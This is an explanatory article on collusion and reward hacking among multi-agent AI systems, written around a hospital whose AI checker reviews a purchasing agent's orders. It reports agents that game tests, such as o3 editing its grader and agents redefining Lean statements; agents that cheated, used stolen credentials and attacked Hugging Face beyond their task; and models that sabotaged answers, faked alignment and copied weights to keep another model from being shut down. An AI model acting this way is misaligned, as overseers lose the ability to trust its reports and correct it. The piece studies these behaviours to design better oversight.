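Paying for reports is only one of the measures people use against collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts these measures into five groups and proposes an AI version of each. The last column gives the likely effect of each measure on the repeated game.

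| Measure | Among people | Among AI systems | Effect on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion | Penalise, restrict or exclude systems that collude | Lowers R |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by exposing the truck cartel | Spare or reward the first system to report | Raises T |
| Monitoring and audits | Regulators screen electricity bids for suspicious patterns | Record messages and actions, and audit some at random | Lowers R by making penalties more likely |
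| Market design | Bidders submit sealed offers | Use one-off encounters and changing identities | Lowers δ |
| Governance | Agencies rotate their inspectors | Rotate the checkers | Lowers δ |

Several small measures together may achieve as much as a large reward. If a silent pair has a 20% chance of a penalty of 5 in each round, R falls from 3 to 2. The threshold then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, as it did when the payoff for reporting alone went up to 9. If the hospital also replaces its checker often enough to keep δ below 0.75, reporting becomes a better choice than silence.

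Some of this has worked in simulations. Idowu and colleagues describe a study of simple pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without explicit agreement. When the researchers penalised a program for charging more than the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, approaching zero for large penalties. But a price above average is easy to measure, and the hospital has no similar number that would reveal a checker's deliberate failure to read page 30.

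Reports also need checking. Suppose the hospital gives a checker 6 points for every accusation it accepts and takes away 2 for every one it rejects. The checker then gains points on average by making false accusations if each has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Two systems could take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the reward. Checking an accusation is hard if the only evidence is one AI's account of what another did.

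Punishment also has problems. A developer can replace a penalised model with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record, whereas a company that colludes keeps its name and bank account. It may also be unclear which system to punish when two have drifted into profitable collusion without either proposing it. Idowu and colleagues warn that when systems expect to deal with each other for a long time, continued collusion can be worth more to them than a one-time grant of immunity. It was worth more to the pair with δ = 0.9.

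### Rewards that the systems could seize

All these rewards work only if the systems need people to get them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical city of sociopaths nominally governed by a few children. The children use a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who informs on the others. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest.

Suppose a checker would get 10 for reporting a plot, or half of the 100 that the plot would seize if it joined and the plot succeeded. If the plot has a 10% chance of success, the checker can expect only 5 from joining, so it does better to report. At 30% it can expect 15, so it does better to join. The two choices are equal at 20%. A reward that keeps one generation of systems honest could therefore fail with the next, even if their values are the same and only their abilities have grown. People can raise the reward, but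 if the plot is certain to succeed, they would have to offer the checker more than half of what the plot would seize.

The supplement adds that the temptation would be greatest if people were using misaligned AIs to help build an aligned superintelligence. Success would permanently end those AIs' chance of taking control, so they would search hardest for a way to collude just before the work was finished.

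This calculation also assumes that the plotters would share what they took. If the checker thinks there is only a 50% chance that the agent would hand over the checker's half, joining a plot with a 30% chance of success is worth 7.5, and reporting is again the better choice. Distrust between the systems would then protect people. Sceptics would reply that superintelligences could verify each other's commitments, so the argument depends on whether the systems could trust each other.

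A system can seize a reward on a very small scale, without taking over a city. In one of METR's transcripts, the o3 model did this by editing the function that graded its work. If the hospital's checker could change its own score in the same way, it would not need to earn points by reporting the agent.

Yudkowsky told Drexler he could accept that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate with each other. He asked what people would do with them to stop stronger systems from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler would use them for engineering, planning and simulated attacks, so that people could build strong defences first. Yudkowsky thought it safer, though still likely to fail, to build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem. AIs that have to catch each other lying must learn to think about deception, and he would prefer an AI that sets off an alarm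 if it starts thinking about other minds at all.

The hospital can't follow that advice, because a checker would be easy to fool if it never considered whether the agent might be misleading it. But the hospital faces the weaker form of the problem, since neither of its systems can take over the hospital. It can limit what the agent can offer the checker, deny the checker access to its own score, and plant unsafe orders to see whether the checker reports them. It would have to repeat those tests whenever it upgraded either system.

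## What groups of AI agents have done together

AI systems have misbehaved together in simulated markets, in experiments and in one real attack, but they weren't always colluding. An agent may copy another agent's cheat without any agreement between them, or help another agent simply because it was asked. These cases call for different remedies, since a reward for reporting can break up a deal but does little to stop an agent from picking up a shortcut from a shared file.

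### Prices that rose without an agreement

Rival sellers are supposed to restrain each other's prices, so pricing software was an early test of whether programs would learn to stop competing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices, estimated the profit from each, and gradually came to favour the more profitable ones. Nobody told the programs to cooperate and they couldn't communicate, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then climbed back to the high price. Punishment of this kind can sustain collusion in a repeated game.

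Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave the same job to language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Prices again rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much they rose. Other economists doubt that the simpler programs had learned to threaten each other. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin argue that high prices can also result when programs stop exploring too early and never discover that undercutting is profitable.

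These programs all pursued profit, and a high price earned each of them more. A checker rewarded for catching bad orders has a different incentive. The pricing studies show that two systems can find a shared interest without communicating, but not that a checker and an agent would have one.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used and started leaving messages there. According to METR, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files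 by July 13.

The agents soon found a way to work out the answers the test required. But they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they tried to fool it. Without being appointed, one agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, grew out of this work, mainly because the agents hoped to find clues there about how the grader worked.

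As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had. Hundreds of agents had pooled their research for days without correcting the mistake. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, so this may be another case of similar systems sharing an error. The agents had also all been reading the same board.

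METR looked at 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. The agents didn't end the attack themselves. Many of their runs stopped at the same time early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

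### Why they joined, and who refused

The investigators had AI reviewers sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
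| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target software reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These labels, which METR didn't have time to check carefully, suggest that most agents wanted to pass their own tests and thought the attack might help. Agents with a common interest like this can cooperate without bargaining.

But agents also gave help that did nothing for their own scores. Most shared their discoveries freely, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to sacrifice it, but agreed after others urged it to. It believed it already had almost no chance of passing, so it may have had little to lose. Agents explicitly offered to trade help for help in very few of their messages.

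This complicates the idea of paying AI systems to report each other. If an agent helps another simply because it was asked, there is no bribe for the reward to exceed. A large reward might still change the agent's behaviour, but nobody could use the other agent's offer to work out how large it would need to be.

The agents' helpfulness may have come from training, though this is a guess. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some settings, and the agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions.

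Outright refusal was rare. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

In one case, an agent did restrain another. The first agent had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board whether it should. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access) and vetoed it, and the first agent obeyed. The veto worked because the first agent had asked for an opinion and was willing to accept it. A hospital couldn't assume that its purchasing agent would do the same. The second agent had itself found the stolen credentials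 that the group was using.

No agent alerted a person, though a search of all the transcripts found three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one, and some raised the problem on the message board instead.

The incident shows that agents can't be relied on to check one another unasked, and that a plan to keep two systems apart can fail through something its designers didn't recognise as a communication channel. It can't show that a designed checker would have joined in, because none of these agents had the job of checking another. A designed checker would have instructions to report and somewhere to send its reports.

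### A hundred mathematicians and a reporting channel

Agents did complain when they had a way to do so. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026), Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind set 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical problems. According to Kumari's *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026), the agents could talk on a public board, send private messages, read accepted proofs in a shared library and file complaints through a feedback system. Their instructions prohibited cheating.

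The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that a proof checker can read. One agent found that it could redefine symbols in a problem, which turned a hard statement into a trivial one with a valid proof. By then the group had solved 37 problems honestly. The cheat spread through the library and private messages in about 27 minutes, and the agents used it to get proofs accepted for the remaining 34 problems.

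Of 100 agents, all copies of one model, about 9% used the exploit from the start and another 5% took it up after initially following the rules. About 24% became whistleblowers, and 62% never noticed the exploit. So among the roughly 38 agents that knew about it, more complained about it than used it. This split is encouraging because it shows that copies of a model don't always make the same choice, and a few may object when others go along.

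The complaints were also good. One agent lost a difficult problem to a cheat, found the trick in the library, warned others and filed bug reports. It then stopped work until somebody restored the integrity of the system. Another tested the weakness before reporting it publicly. Several proposed comparing the statement that had been proved with the one the researchers had set, which would have addressed the cause, unlike adding more forbidden words to the checking program.

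None of this stopped the cheating, because the whistleblowers couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block another agent, and nobody was watching the feedback system in real time. An accepted proof closed a problem permanently, so honest agents kept losing to faster, dishonest ones. A hospital could do better by letting its partner hold an order until a person has read the complaint. The case study covered only one group with one weak proof-checking system, so its proportions of cheats and whistleblowers may not carry over to other settings.

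### One accepted cheat

Competition, messages and the library all influenced that group at once. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that separated some of these influences, using 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish the task as specified.

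Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a file showing what their teammates had submitted. When the file contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. When the file contained only honest work, 4% did.

The acceptance mark affected how often agents copied a cheat. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents could also treat the rules as permission to cheat, even with no cheat in view. One sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated.

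The agents were imitating their teammate, not colluding with it, because the teammate gained nothing from being copied. Vaid suggests that they may have treated the mark as permission, or that the file may have given them a method that works. Agents often cited the mark in their written reasoning ("past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable"). Both explanations probably contribute, since most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which gave them a method but no permission.

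In one experiment similar to the hospital's arrangement, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 workers that saw one went on to cheat.

The reviewer and the workers were copies of the same model. The model nearly always cheated as a worker after seeing an accepted cheat, but it recognised cheating almost every time when reviewing. This is good evidence that a role can matter as much as which model fills it, although cheats written for a particular test input are fairly easy to spot.

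Whether the reviewer failed depends on what people wanted from it. If it made errors at the same rate on those 59 new cheats, it would probably approve none of them, which would make it an excellent restraint on bad work. But the workers had become more inclined to cheat, and would be more dangerous if the reviewer ever stopped working. The hospital could avoid teaching its agent in this way by keeping rejected orders out of any record the agent reads. Vaid recommends testing that remedy, which the experiments didn't try.

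Handing the work to a new agent may also help. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, starting with an empty file, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### What a warning can do

An honest agent can slow the spread of cheating by warning its teammates. In one of Vaid's experiments, a file of six teammates' work included one unmarked cheat, and 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings.

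Timing made a large difference. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unmarked, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it. The hospital's partner should therefore object before an order goes through, because afterwards the order's success is evidence against the objection.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. No work was marked as accepted. After three rounds, 30% of the other agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Cheating passed mainly between neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

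A quarter of each network was honest by design, so a single partner among hundreds of agents probably wouldn't have the same effect. Honest agents that stay silent may even do harm. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the file was empty. The cheating in the networks stopped on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

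Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the result doesn't establish how the model would behave as a purchasing agent under pressure to save money.

### A different ranking, and how cheats die out

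In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until those models cheated on coding tests, then gave their work to other models as examples. After seeing ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. These results, from earlier models, are almost the reverse of what a buyer might otherwise conclude, that Claude models resist imitation and OpenAI's don't.

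GPT-5.5 looked less resistant after it had failed. When it received an error report and could try again, it cheated in up to 30% of cases, depending on whose work it had seen. A test of first attempts only would not have detected this.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a cheat will spread. Suppose a small fraction x of the work that passes is cheating, and each agent sees k pieces of passing work. Its chance of seeing a cheat is about kx. If an agent that sees one cheat copies it successfully with probability θ, each attempt produces about kxθ new cheats. Honest work passes at a rate u, so the fraction of passing work that is cheating becomes roughly x multiplied by:

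R = kθ / u

The cheat spreads when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. If each agent sees five pieces of work and θ is 6%, then R is 0.5 on tasks where honest attempts pass 60% of the time and 1.5 on harder tasks where only 20% pass. In practice, difficulty helps a cheat spread both by leaving less honest work to copy and by giving agents more reason to look for a shortcut.

Similarly, in the experiments, one cheat became more common on hard tasks along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, even after the original cheater was gone. The comments justifying it, which nobody had designed to spread, also became more frequent and more persuasive as agents passed the code on.

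A checker that reads work before other agents see it can lower R. If it blocks 90% of cheats and wrongly rejects 20% of honest work, an R of 1.5 falls to about 0.19. Hu and colleagues tested separate AI verifiers, which blocked most cheats, but even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers also let more cheats through when told that the code had passed its tests, so the hospital should not tell its checker that an order has passed the agent's own tests.

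Cheating can also win an agent more work. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating model assign tasks among four coders after seeing their past submissions and pass rates. Several coordinators chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. They did so because they trusted a misleading record, not because they were copying the cheating or protecting the cheater.

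### Which models report a cheating colleague

In most of these experiments an agent could ignore another's misconduct. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, measured whether agents would report it to the user. They formed 420 teams, each with three agents built on the same model and a fourth that followed a script. The three agents each had a programming task with a faulty test, and to add pressure, their instructions said that three earlier attempts had failed. The scripted teammate then said it had cheated, said it had left the test failing and explained why, or stayed silent.

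The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated in each case, and the percentage whose final report mentioned the teammate's cheating after the teammate had confessed.

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate | Reported the cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90–97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 45 | 98 | 20 or less |
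| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98 | 98 | 20 or less |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 or less |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 73 | 77 | 20 or less |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78 | 73 | 90 | 20 or less |

Across all the models, an honest teammate lowered cheating from 63% to 56% and a cheating one raised it to 66%. These effects are much smaller than Vaid's, probably because most of the agents under pressure cheated anyway and the teammate only described its cheat, with no working code and no sign that it had been accepted. The teammate had a large effect on DeepSeek's model in both directions, which the averages don't show. Many agents running other models had written their cheat before the teammate spoke.

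An honest partner can therefore restrain an agent by example, but only if the agent is still undecided. This effect may also depend on which other models are in the group. In 60 further teams that mixed models from three companies, 65% of agents cheated when they had an honest teammate and 60% when they had a silent one, although these teams were too few and too varied to support a firm conclusion.

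Nobody had asked the agents to report anyone, but the Claude models reported their teammate in about nine out of ten cases. GPT-5.6 Sol had little chance to do so because it submitted its work without reading the teammate's message. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team chat made no clear difference. When told, 31% reported the teammate, compared with 29% otherwise.

This suggests that a hospital's choice of model for a checker matters more than a notice about auditing. But the teammate had confessed in plain words, so Ozer and colleagues measured willingness to report and not the ability to find hidden misconduct, which a checker also needs. The agents were also reporting a stranger that had done nothing for them, and the report had no stated consequences for that teammate.

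### When acting against another model means shutting it down

Some models behave differently when another model faces shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, placed models in situations where carrying out a task would lead to another model's shutdown. In one situation, described by Toback (2026) in *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That*, a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

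All eight models named in the study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect the other model, though the user had not given them that goal. They introduced errors into their answers, changed settings to prevent the shutdown, pretended to be aligned, or copied the other model's weights elsewhere.

The other model didn't have to offer anything in return, unlike in the bargain that sceptics expect between superintelligences. The researchers, quoted by Fortune (2026), suggest that the models may be reproducing human patterns of protecting others, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". For people relying on a checker, the result could be as bad as collusion. It would also be harder to prevent by setting the two systems' rewards against each other, because the checker would protect the agent even without gaining anything.

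These scenarios were invented, so the finding that every model sometimes protected another doesn't show how often a trained checker would do so in ordinary work. The Claude models that readily reported a cheating teammate were also newer than the ones in this study. But the hospital's checker might one day have to recommend permanently withdrawing the purchasing agent. The hospital could plant the same unsafe orders twice, tell the checker on only one occasion that its report might lead to the agent's deletion, and see whether it reports fewer orders that time.
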